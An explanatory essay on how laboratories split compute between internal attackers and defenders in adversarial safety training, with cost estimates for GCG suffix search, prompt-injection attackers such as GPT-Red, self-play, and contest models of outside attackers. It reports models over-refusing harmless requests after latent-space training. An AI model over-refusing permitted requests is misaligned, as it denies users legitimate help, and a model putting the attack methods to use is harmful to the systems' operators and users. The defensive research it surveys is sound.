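# How to split compute between attackers and defenders in adversarial safety training

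## What is being divided, and between whom

Adversarial safety training is a method for making a language model harder to misuse. A laboratory runs an attacking model or search procedure against its own model, collects the inputs that cause failures, and trains its model to handle them properly. Finding failures and training on them both use compute, the processing done by chips, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute for a safety training run therefore has to divide it between the two.

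The model under training is the defender, and whatever the laboratory runs to find its failures is the internal attacker. Search compute is everything spent on finding inputs that make the defender fail, including any training of the internal attacker. Update compute is what the laboratory spends on changing the defender's weights in response. The quantity to choose is the search share:

$$\text{search share} = \frac{\text{search compute}}{\text{search compute} + \text{update compute}}$$

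If the attacker's share of compute is close to zero, the defender trains repeatedly on a few outdated attacks. If it is close to one, the laboratory finds many failures but has too little compute left to train most of them out of the model.

The amounts of compute involved have become large. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an internal attacker that OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to hijack it. OpenAI trained this attacker with roughly as much compute as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production GPT-5 models, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for good answers and actions. OpenAI then used the attacker to generate training prompts for GPT-5.6.

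### The training loop

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues use a simple version of the loop. They worked mostly with classifiers built from open language models, such as a spam filter. In each round they attacked the current model on a random subset of the training data and added 200 newly attacked examples to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from untouched data, and saved a copy of the model. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate (the fraction of attempted attacks that make the defender fail) from above 90% to below 20%.

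The mix includes ordinary data because a model that refuses everything resists every attack, and training on attacks alone rewards that behavior. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, therefore put harmful and harmless requests into each batch of defender training and reward helpful answers to the harmless ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, also have the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious, and the defender loses reward if it refuses them. This training guards against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and its compute has to come out of the update side of the budget.

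What each side of the budget pays for is easiest to see in a theorem from Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, and every attack still unresolved has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of turning up in each round. Suppose also that every discovered attack gets an effective repair and that repairs last. Then the loop eventually covers all $N$ attacks, and

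$$t \ge \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

rounds are enough to do so with probability at least $1-\delta$. Doubling the chance of discovery halves the number of rounds that the bound requires. Search compute buys a higher $\epsilon$, while update compute buys the repairs and their permanence. The theorem assumes the repairs and their permanence outright, which is generous, since Majumdar and Chavan themselves point out that later fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training. A laboratory that skimped on updates would break the assumptions, and a high $\epsilon$ would not save it.

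### What an attack success rate measures

Most of the evidence on both sides of the split consists of attack success rates, which are often not comparable with each other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons to judging two medical treatments by the three-year survival rate of one and the two-year rate of the other. An attack success rate depends on the threat model (what the attacker wants and what access it has), the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and how many tries count as one attempt.

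The number of tries alone can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working on each try, independent of the others. If it gets a hundred tries against the same model and counts as successful when any of them works, its success rate is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

The work on GPT-Red uses both conventions. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, for a given number of queries to the defender. A chart in *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, averages over all attempts. The reported rate depends just as much on the kind of attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the conversation itself. For one especially strong class of direct injection, the announcement gives only "below 10%", and in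 an exercise with injections hidden in outside content, Wallace and colleagues report a rate below 4%. None of these is the single attack success rate of GPT-5.6. To be usable, a figure needs a stated attack budget and a rule for what counts as failure. Howe and colleagues, for example, test only on examples that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that they don't count its ordinary errors as vulnerability.

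### The min-max objective

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The attacker may add any alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, such as changes to an image too small for a person to notice. The loss $L$ increases as the model's answer gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that makes the loss on each input as large as possible. The outer minimisation is training,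 which finds the weights that make the average of those losses as small as possible.

This formula does not include a compute budget. It assumes the attacker always finds the worst alteration, whereas a real search only gets closer to it by using more compute. This hardly mattered for Mądry and colleagues. On their two image datasets, the attacker's loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and 100,000 random restarts on the same image ended at very similar values, so more search of that kind would have gained little. By contrast, Howe and colleagues found that attacks on language models kept improving smoothly as they added compute, whether or not the models had been adversarially trained. When search does not level off early, it matters how much compute the attacker gets.

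Liu and colleagues carry the objective over to language models:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y_D$, and a separate scoring model assigns a reward $r$ between −1 and 1. The defender now maximises and the attacker minimises, because $r$ rises with good behaviour, whereas $L$ rose with error. Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, then the defender's reply to any prompt is safe according to the scoring model. They add that reaching an exact equilibrium is hard in practice. The theorem is also of limited use for choosing the split, because it describes where training might end, not how much compute to give each side along the way.

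### Three different divisions

"Balancing attack and defence" can refer to any of three divisions, and readers can easily mistake an answer about one for an answer about another.

The search share divides compute within a single training run, though the line between the two sides takes some care to draw. GPT-Red queries a defender many times while it works on an attack, and the training procedure keeps only the final attack and discards the intermediate exchanges. These queries count as search compute because their purpose is to find attacks, even though they run on the defender's weights. OpenAI also trained a population of other defenders alongside GPT-Red to keep it improving. For GPT-5.6, which came later, that whole run was search, but its compute need not all be assigned to one model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes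 its trained attacker as a reusable tool for stress-testing models, and a laboratory that reuses its attacker can divide the compute used to train it among several defenders.

More broadly, the laboratory divides its safety budget among testing before release, training, and responding to incidents afterwards. Much of this spending is on people. OpenAI uses GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testers, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring, and money spent on any of these is not available for a bigger training run. Majumdar and Chavan model part of this choice, with a defender that can pay to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them or to repair the damage faster afterwards. In their numerical experiments, faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

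Testing and training can also compete for the same attacks. For one of their evaluations, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. Training on all of them might have made the model more robust, but OpenAI would have had a worse idea of how robust it was.

The laboratory's compute can also be compared with that of outside attackers, meaning anyone beyond the laboratory who tries to make the released model misbehave. Howe and colleagues measured something close to this on their spam task. When the defender's adversarial-training compute doubled, an attacker needed less than double the compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. That is discouraging for defenders, at least at a fixed model size (larger models were harder to attack). A laboratory might respond by putting more compute into defence, or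 by relying less on training and more on other safeguards, but the result does not show what fraction of a training run should go to search.

### A tool and an opponent

The internal attacker belongs to the laboratory, although the research literature describes training in the language of games. Liu and colleagues give their attacker and defender opposing rewards, which formally makes training a zero-sum game. But one set of weights plays both parts, and the same people decide what each part is rewarded for and when training stops. The laboratory loses nothing when the internal attacker wins a round. If anything, it should worry when the attacker stops winning. In the method that Bullwinkel and colleagues use, a group of attempts that all earn the same reward contributes nothing to learning, so the defender learns nothing about resisting attacks from an attacker that fails completely every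 time.

Choosing the search share is therefore a planning problem, with one decision-maker and one budget. Write $C_s$ for search compute, $C_u$ for update compute and $C$ for the total. The laboratory wants to

$$\text{minimise } F(C_s, C_u; A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_s + C_u = C,$$

where $F$ is the rate at which outside attackers with budget $A$ succeed against the finished model, and over-refusal stays within some agreed limit. Nothing in the problem calls for an even split, or for a fair fight between the two models.

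Outside attackers, not the laboratory, set their budget $A$, and they can do so after seeing the defenses. Majumdar and Chavan treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The defender invests, and the attacker then chooses how hard to search. Since the two sides are real opponents, it makes sense to use economists' tools for contests, such as formulas that turn both sides' spending into chances of winning.

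One could object that the internal attacker exists to imitate outside attackers, so training should follow the same logic as the real contest. This is partly right, but a plan is only as good as the imitation, which can be poor. Howe and colleagues trained defenders against attacks that add text at the end of a prompt, and found that no model size reliably resisted similar attacks placed at the beginning. GPT-Red works under rules about which tool responses or files it may alter, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. More search for the wrong kinds of attack would lower the attack success rate in training but do little to protect the released model.

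A laboratory controls its internal attacker, but not the people attacking its product. If the internal attacker imitates those people poorly, the laboratory can retrain it, widen the range of things it may alter, or give it access that no outsider has. The laboratory can also switch it off or keep it out of outsiders' hands. OpenAI, for example, keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that outsiders cannot use the attacking skills GPT-Red was trained in.

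### What more compute buys

Planning the split requires an estimate of what further compute would achieve on each side. Researchers often summarise this with a power law,

$$\text{result} = k \times (\text{compute})^{b},$$

in which $k$ is a constant and $b$ is the returns exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the spending buys twice the result, because $4^{0.5} = 2$. So if 100 units of search turned up 30 distinct failures (invented numbers), 400 units would turn up 60. An exponent of 1 would mean that double the spending always bought double the result, and anything between 0 and 1 means diminishing returns.

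Attack success rates cannot exceed 100%, but a power law has no ceiling, so one option is to apply the power law to the odds of success, which are successes divided by failures. Howe and colleagues plot many of their results on a log-odds scale, where a power law in the odds appears as a straight line if compute is also on a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of 0.5, quadrupling an attacker's compute would double the odds from 1/9 to 2/9, raising the success rate from 10% to about 18%. Search and updates each have their own exponent, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equal.

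## Counting the compute each side uses

A laboratory can calculate its search share only if it measures both sides of the budget in the same unit, usually arithmetic operations. Engineers can estimate the number of operations from $N$, the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and $D$, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. A forward pass, which computes the model's output from its input, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so it takes about $2ND$ operations. A backward pass, which computes how changes to the weights would affect the loss, takes about twice as many, or $4ND$. Training requires both passes, so it takes about $6ND$.

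Howe and colleagues take these approximations from earlier work on scaling laws and add up the cost of adversarial training as

$$C_{\text{adv}} = C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{search}}.$$

The first term is update compute and the second is search compute. The researchers counted the forward and backward passes in each round and converted the counts into operations with the formulas above.

Search can account for a different share of a run's compute when measured in chip hours rather than operations. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so it takes more hours than you would expect from its operation count.

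### One round of text search

Howe and colleagues did not publish the share of compute they spent on search, but it can be estimated from their recipe, which attacks 200 examples and makes one pass over 1,000 training examples in each round. Their main attack was greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an iterative search for a short string of tokens that makes the model fail when added to a prompt. Each iteration uses one forward and one backward pass to find promising single-token changes, then runs a forward pass on each of 128 candidates and keeps the best.

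If every example is $D$ tokens long, one iteration on one example costs

$$6ND + 128 \times 2ND = 262ND.$$

Training on one example costs $6ND$, so a single iteration of the attack costs as much as training on about 44 examples.

The number of iterations rose from 8 to 64 over the course of training, because attacks of a fixed strength hardly ever worked on the models from later rounds. The estimated cost of a round at each end of that schedule is:

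| | 8 iterations | 64 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Search on 200 examples | 419,200 $ND$ | 3,353,600 $ND$ |
| Updates on 1,000 examples | 6,000 $ND$ | 6,000 $ND$ |
| Search share | 98.6% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that every iteration runs in full and that the software reuses nothing between passes. The second assumption overstates the compute used by the search. GCG changed only the end of the prompt, so the software could store and reuse the model's work on the unchanged beginning, which is called caching. (Attacks at the start of the prompt prevent caching, and Howe and colleagues found that they took much more compute to run.) If caching cut the compute needed to test each candidate to a twentieth, the search share would be about 83% at 8 iterations and 98% at 64. If attacks also stopped as soon as they worked, after two iterations on average, the share would be 56%.

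Published totals help narrow this range. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the data that Howe and colleagues released for Pythia, a family of open language models. On the spam task, the total compute, including search, needed to reduce the attack success rate to 10% was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest of the eight models and 0.03% for the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

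The update part of those totals has a ceiling. Howe and colleagues left out prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, so a round of training on 1,000 examples covered at most about a million tokens, compared with 300 billion in pretraining. That is 0.00033% of pretraining compute per round. The largest model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, so updates cost at most about 0.0017% and 0.02% of pretraining compute respectively. In both cases this is less than a tenth of Canale's total, which leaves more than nine tenths for search, whatever the caching did. (One passage in the original appendix describes the training set as growing each round, but the detailed account of the recipe gives a constant 1,000 examples, as does Canale.)

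Almost all of the "defence compute" in this line of work goes to the laboratory's own attacks. If doubling it makes a model more robust, we can infer little about the effect of doubling the weight updates alone. The comparisons also count the two sides differently, because Howe and colleagues count the compute an attacker uses on a single input, whereas the defender's total covers every example attacked during training.

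Search takes 99% of the defender's compute because GCG needs so much of it. An attack that needed less compute would have lowered that share in the same recipe, even if no one had decided to search less. So the figure doesn't mean that a defender should use 99% of its compute on search.

### Image classifiers

In the original recipe for image classifiers, the number of attack steps determines the search share. Mądry and colleagues altered each image in 7 small steps on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, and in 40 steps on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Every step takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, and so does the weight update that follows. With $K$ steps per update, search takes $K/(K+1)$ of the passes, which is 7/8 for CIFAR10 and 40/41, or about 98%, for MNIST. Mądry and colleagues saved some compute by attacking each image from only one random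 starting point at a time, because the same image would come up again later in training with a new starting point.

Measured training times roughly agree with the formula. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for training with seven attack steps. The extra time is 86% of the total, close to the 7/8 the formula gives. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with more categories, the extra time was 60% of the total with two attack steps and 84% with seven, compared with 67% and 88% from the formula.

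They then removed nearly all of the extra computation. The backward pass that produces the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the image, so their "free" method uses one pass to update both. It trains on the same batch of images several times in a row, adjusting the attack each time, and goes through the dataset proportionally fewer times. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. The classifier labelled 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the classifier trained the slow way. On unaltered images it was slightly worse, at 86.0% against 87.3%.

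A run like this has no single correct search share, because the share depends on how the shared passes are counted. If they all count as ordinary training, search accounts for 5 of 785 minutes, or less than 1%. If they are split between the two sides, search accounts for about half. More repeats also mean fewer distinct batches in the same training time, a drawback the compute figures don't capture. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.5% with two repeats to 83.9% with ten.

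How much compute the free method saves depends on the comparison. *Fast is better than free* (2020) objects that it still needed over 200 epochs and more than ten hours on CIFAR10, where ordinary training can take minutes. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) counted 80 million backward passes for seven-step training and the same number for the free method with eight repeats. Training with a single attack step took 20 million, about half of them used to search for attacks by the $K/(K+1)$ rule. The free method saves compute only if the number of epochs is cut. Image researchers still use it nonetheless, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trains its robust models with it.

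### AlphaStar's exploiters

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, learned partly by playing against opponents trained to beat it. The final version came out of a league of three main agents, one for each of the game's races, and nine exploiters. DeepMind (2019) compares the exploiters to a practice partner who exposes a friend's flaws rather than trying to beat every possible opponent. Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, so the exploiters used 75% of the total chip time.

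The exploiters' 75% is only loosely comparable to the share of compute spent searching for weaknesses. The main agents also found each other's weaknesses by playing one another, so some of the remaining 25% was search too. But six of the nine exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league, including past versions, not just in the agents DeepMind meant to keep.

A larger proportion of exploiters doesn't guarantee a better league. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller imitation of AlphaStar's league, trained with fewer resources and using four exploiters to one main agent. The main agent kept improving during training, but the league remained limited in strength and variety of strategy. The two projects differed in so many other ways that we can't tell whether the ratio was the cause.

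### Cheaper attacks on language models

Newer methods for language models use much less compute per attack than GCG does. Latent-space attacks, for example, alter the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) instead of searching for words. Because activations can change by tiny amounts, an attack can follow the gradient directly, as in the image case, without testing 128 candidates at every step. Howe and colleagues describe such attacks as more compute-efficient than GCG and think the attacks might shift the balance towards the defender, but give no figures. As a rough guess from the compute formulas, if each attack took eight gradient steps (an assumed number), attacking 200 examples would take 9,600 $ND$. With the same 6,000 $ND$ of updates, search would account for 62% of the total.

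Using less compute doesn't help if the training spoils the model. Liu and colleagues tested a latent-space method, LLM-LAT, on two open models. Both models then refused almost all harmful requests, but they also began refusing harmless requests that look unsafe. On one set of such harmless requests, compliance fell from 92% to 0.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 95% to 55% for Qwen2.5 7B. This result covers only one method and two models, and it doesn't show that the attack's low compute use caused the extra refusals.

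The other way to save compute is to train an attacking model that writes each attack in one go. If the attacker is the same size as the defender and writes $D$ tokens, an attack takes about $2ND$ FLOPs. Eight uncached iterations of GCG take $2{,}096ND$, roughly a thousand times as much. But the attacker must be trained first, which can take a great deal of compute, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-Red. Most of the search compute then goes into training, so producing ten attacks takes nearly as much in total as producing ten thousand, and the compute per attack depends on how long the attacker stays useful.

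### Who pays for the defender's answers

With a trained attacker, it also becomes harder to say which side a given operation belongs to. In reinforcement learning, the score that a judge model gives the defender's answer helps to train both the attacker and the defender. Suppose for simplicity that all three models have $N$ parameters and process $D$ tokens per exchange. The costs are then:

| Step | Operations | Side |
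|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes a prompt | $2ND$ | Search |
| Defender answers | $2ND$ | Shared |
| Judge scores the exchange | $2ND$ | Shared |
| Attacker update | $6ND$ | Search |
| Defender update | $6ND$ | Update |

The total is $18ND$, of which $8ND$ is clearly search. The search share is 12/18, or 67%, if the two shared steps count as search, and 8/18, or 44%, if they count as part of the update. The defender's answers account for half of that difference. With the judge's compute split evenly, the search share is 61% if the answers count as search and 50% if they don't.

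The gap can be much wider with training methods that have the defender answer the same attack several times and compare the results. With eight answers per attack, the shared steps use $32ND$ of compute and the defender's updates use $48ND$, while the attacker's own compute stays at $8ND$. The search share is then between 9% and 45%, depending on how much of the shared compute is counted as search.

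Real systems also use compute in other ways. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, the judge had 7 billion parameters, while the models they trained had between 3 and 14 billion. For the smallest defender, the judge used more than twice as much compute per token as the defender used to answer. Their method also compares the model in training with its original version to stop it from drifting too far, which takes additional forward passes.

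A sensible rule is to assign the compute for each answer according to the answer's purpose. GPT-Red's queries to its defenders, for example, count as search. If the defender trains on the answer, at least part of the compute belongs to updates, because the defender would have needed an answer to learn from anyway. A laboratory that publishes the share of compute used for search should state its rule, or give two figures, one counting all the answers as search and the other counting them all as updates.

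The rule for dividing shared compute matters less than it may seem for the laboratory's own decisions, because the laboratory needs to know how much compute a little more of each activity would take. Under the assumptions of the table, trying one more attack (writing it, answering it and judging it) takes $6ND$, and so does one more pass of training on an answer that the laboratory already has. Neither amount depends on the rule.

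### One model in both roles

The division is even less clear when the attacker and defender share a single set of weights, as in the method that Liu and colleagues use. Each weight update uses a mixture of attacks and answers, and training the model as an attacker also changes the weights it later uses as a defender. By the definitions used so far, compute used to train the internal attacker is search compute, but here it also alters the model that the laboratory intends to release.

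One option is to count training samples by role. Liu and colleagues had the attacker rewrite half of the prompts and gave the other half to the defender unchanged. For every 100 prompts, the model produced 50 attacks and 100 answers, so attacks made up a third of the samples.

Another way to count each side's compute is to compare the self-play run with one that trains only the defender, on fixed prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-play took 2 hours 43 minutes and defender-only training took 1 hour 51 minutes. The extra time is 32% of the self-play run. The figure for Qwen2.5 7B is 31%, so the two methods of counting agree well on these runs.

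They agree less well once ordinary training is added. To preserve conversational quality, Liu and colleagues also ran versions of both methods with additional training on harmless material. In these runs, self-play on Llama took 3 hours 33 minutes and defender-only training took 3 hours 35 minutes. On Qwen, self-play still took 15% longer. Liu and colleagues cite the Llama result as evidence of efficiency, but the self-play model still had to write attacks and learn from them, and adding the same kind of extra training to both runs should not eliminate a 52-minute difference. More likely, total running time also reflects other differences between the runs, which makes it a poor measure of search.

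Dividing the compute by hardware is no easier, because the trained model and the judge took turns on the same four GPUs. To separate the compute, a laboratory has to log tokens and passes by role during the run. It also has to decide whether to count work done beforehand. The starting prompts in these experiments came from an existing public dataset, so neither running time includes the compute that produced them. A laboratory that has to create its own prompts would use compute on that as well.

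## Modelling the contest with outside attackers

A laboratory decides how much to spend on training its model, but it has to guess how hard outsiders will then try to break it. Economists model such problems with contest success functions, which turn both sides' spending into chances of winning. The best known comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 used it to study firms competing for government favours. If the attacker spends $x$ and the defender spends $y$, the attacker wins with probability

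$$p = \frac{x^r}{x^r + y^r}.$$

The exponent $r$ controls how strongly spending affects who wins. The attacker's odds of winning are $(x/y)^r$, so an attacker who spends twice as much as the defender wins 59% of the time if $r$ is 0.5, 67% if it is 1 and 80% if it is 2. When $r$ is very large, the bigger spender almost always wins. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (De Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls contests with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding", because the side that spends less has a chance of winning that is larger than its share of the spending.

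Tullock's formula treats the two sides alike. A weighted version, which Derek Clark and Christian Riis derived in 1998, drops that requirement:

$$p = \frac{x^r}{x^r + w\,y^r}.$$

With a weight $w$ of 3, the attacker wins only a quarter of the time when both sides spend the same.

Tullock's formula isn't the only reasonable one. In *Contest success functions*, Skaperdas (1996) derived two common types from lists of basic assumptions. In one, which includes Tullock's, the chances of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' spending. In the other, they depend on the difference. *New contest success functions* (2014) traces the two types to different invariances. The chances stay the same in the ratio form when both sides multiply their spending by the same number, and in the difference form when both add the same amount. The economist Hirshleifer championed the difference form and thought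 it at least as interesting as Tullock's. But applied to compute, it would mean that a lead of ten GPU-hours gives the same chance of winning at 1,010 against 1,000 as at 20 against 10.

### A race between two searches

Tullock's formula with $r = 1$ also follows from a simple race. Suppose a released model has one flaw, and the attacker and the defender are both looking for it. Each side's chance of finding it in the next hour stays the same however long the search has lasted, which means that search times follow an exponential distribution. Let the attacker find flaws at rate $\lambda$ and the defender at rate $\mu$. The attacker wins by finding the flaw at some time $t$ when the defender has not yet done so. Adding up over all possible times gives

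$$p = \int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-\lambda t}\, e^{-\mu t}\, dt = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \mu}.$$

Majumdar and Chavan base their security game on this race, with each side's rate proportional to its effort. If $\lambda = \alpha x$ and $\mu = \beta y$, this gives the weighted Tullock formula with $r = 1$ and $w = \beta/\alpha$. An attacker who needs ten days on average wins three times in four against a defender who needs thirty. The exponent $r$ can take other values if the rates grow as a power of spending, for example because people searching in parallel duplicate each other's work.

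The race suits the period after release better than safety training, since the laboratory trains its model before outsiders can access it. We can easily account for this by giving the defender a head start. If the defender in the last example searches alone for thirty days first, it has a 63% chance of finding the flaw before the race begins, and the attacker's overall chance of winning drops from 75% to 28%. The assumption of constant rates is harder to justify, because attackers speed up as they learn from failed attempts and slow down if they run out of ideas.

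### What each side would spend

Let $V$ be the value of the prize to the attacker, whose expected profit is then $pV - x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero gives the most profitable amount to spend:

$$x = rV\,p(1-p).$$

If the defender stands to lose the same $V$, it faces the same equation with $y$ in place of $x$. This gives a Nash equilibrium in which each side spends $rV/4$ and wins half the time. With a prize of \$1 million and $r = 1$, each side spends \$250,000.

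The result holds only if both sides value the prize equally, pay the same for compute and choose without seeing the other's choice, and if the exponent isn't too large. In *Interconnected Contests*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Zhou (2025) assume an exponent of at most 1, which guarantees that an equilibrium in definite amounts exists. In the symmetric two-player case, the formula still works up to $r = 2$, where each side spends half the prize for half a chance of winning it and so breaks even on average. Above 2, both sides would lose money on average by following the formula, so each would rather stay out. But if one side stayed out, the other could win by spending almost nothing, which would give the first side a reason to return. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that no equilibrium in definite amounts exists when every contestant's exponent is above 2.

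A laboratory and an attacker rarely have the same amount at stake. Suppose a working attack is worth \$100,000 to the attacker and would cost the laboratory \$900,000. With $r = 1$, each side's equilibrium spending is proportional to its stake. The attacker spends \$9,000, the laboratory spends \$81,000, and the attacker wins 10% of the time.

The laboratory also usually moves first, so it needs to know how an attacker would respond to a given level of defence. For $r = 1$, the attacker's best response is

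$$x^* = \sqrt{Vy} - y$$

as long as $y$ is less than $V$, and zero otherwise. For a prize of \$100,000 the responses are:

| Defender spends | Attacker's best response | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$9,000 | 90% |
| \$25,000 | \$25,000 | 50% |
| \$64,000 | \$16,000 | 20% |
| \$81,000 | \$9,000 | 10% |
| \$100,000 | \$0 | 0% |

Better defence at first leads the attacker to spend more, and later to spend less. An increase in attacks therefore does not prove that the defence is failing. Majumdar and Chavan find the same pattern in their fuller game. As the defender gets better at finding flaws, the attacker's effort can rise, but the chance of a compromise never does.

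Whether the attacker gives up, as in the last row of the table, depends on the exponent $r$. When $r$ is below 1, the first dollar of attack spending brings an enormous return, so spending a little is always worthwhile. With $r = 0.5$ and the defender spending \$100,000, the attacker's best response is to spend about \$8,800 and win 23% of the time. In such a contest, a laboratory can make attacks rarer and less successful, but it can't make them unprofitable.

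### From the attack curve to the offense-defense slope

None of this would be much use if attacks on language models followed a different kind of curve. In the experiments that Howe and colleagues ran, the log-odds of success rose roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of attack compute increased. They work out what such a line implies. If $k$ is the compute spent on an attack and

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = a\log_{10}k + b,$$

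then

$$p = \frac{10^b k^a}{1 + 10^b k^a} = \frac{k^a}{k^a + 10^{-b}}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $10^b$ gives the last expression, which is the weighted Tullock formula with $a$ as the attacker's exponent. The constant $10^{-b}$ takes the place of the defender's spending and covers everything that makes this model hard to attack.

Howe and colleagues also point out that the success rate grows as $k^a$ when attacks rarely work, and that the failure rate shrinks as $k^{-a}$ when they nearly always work. With $a = 0.5$, four times the compute would raise a success rate of 0.5% to about 1%, or cut a failure rate of 10% to about 5%.

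Their algebra stops at the attacker's side of the formula, with the defender held fixed. To extend it, let $D$ be defence compute (not the number of tokens, as in the cost formulas) and suppose that

$$p = \frac{k^a}{k^a + q\,D^d},$$

where $q$ is a constant and $d$ is the defender's exponent. This assumes that defence compute acts only by multiplying the defender's term by a power of $D$, and that it leaves the attacker's exponent $a$ alone. Rearranging for the attack compute needed to reach a given success rate gives

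$$k = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\,q\right)^{1/a} D^{\,d/a}.$$

With $p$ held fixed, everything in the brackets is constant, so $k$ grows as $D^{d/a}$. If $D$ rises by 1%, $k$ must rise by about $d/a$ percent to keep the same success rate. The ratio $d/a$ is the offense-defense slope. If defence compute doubles, the attacker must multiply $k$ by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, at a slope of 0.5, by 2 at a slope of 1, and by about 2.83 at a slope of 1.5.

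The slope doesn't depend on the units of compute, because changing them changes only $q$. So it is meaningful even though Howe and colleagues count the attacker's compute per input and the defender's per training run.

In this formula, $D$ is the total defence budget for search and updates, spent according to some fixed recipe. A laboratory that finds a better split between the two would get a higher $q$ or $d$, so its model would be harder to break for the same total budget.

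All the slopes Howe and colleagues measured were below 1, so $d$ is smaller than $a$. Doubling both sides' compute multiplies the attacker's odds of success by $2^{a-d}$. If $a$ were 1 and $d$ were 0.5, a success rate of 2% would rise to 2.8%.

Defence can be worthwhile even when the slope is below 1, because the starting point matters as well. If it costs an attacker \$1,000 to succeed 2% of the time, a slope of 0.5 means that a hundredfold increase in defence compute raises that cost to \$10,000. The increase could be worthwhile for a laboratory if few of its attackers would pay more than \$5,000, but might not be if they stand to gain millions.

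### When both sides scale up

If the exponents stay constant, the balance keeps moving in one direction as both sides spend more. But Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that in many conflicts, growth in spending by both sides tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later.

One of their examples is the search for software vulnerabilities. A system has $N$ vulnerabilities, and each side finds a random selection of them, at a rate of one per unit of effort. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed. If both sides put in effort $x$, up to a maximum of $N$, the attacker ends up with an average of

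$$x\left(1 - \frac{x}{N}\right)$$

usable vulnerabilities. In a system with ten, one unit of effort on each side leaves the attacker with 0.9 usable vulnerabilities. Five units leave 2.5 and eight leave 1.6. At ten units the defender has found everything and the attacker has nothing. At low effort the two sides mostly find different things, which suits the attacker, but the defender's searches eventually cover the whole system.

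Garfinkel and Dafoe list four properties that together are enough to produce this reversal. First, fully defending any one point must reduce attacks there to almost nothing. Second, with enough spending, the defender must be able to fully cover every point. Third, at some lower level of spending, the attacker must be able to exploit gaps. Fourth, the overall attack must do real damage if it succeeds at any point and fail if it succeeds at none.

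Missile defence probably lacks the second property. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target and both sides fire equal numbers, half the missiles get through, whether that is 5 out of 10 or 500 out of 1,000. More spending on both sides therefore only makes things worse for the defender, and interceptors would get in each other's way before there were enough of them to block every missile.

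Safety training looks more like fixing software than like firing interceptors, because a repair isn't used up when it stops an attack. It is much less clear whether a laboratory can reach full coverage. The vulnerability model assumes that no new flaws appear, but new versions of a language model bring new abilities, longer inputs and more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that on an attack surface that grows without limit, a defender can eventually cover every particular attack and still leave some attack uncovered at every moment.

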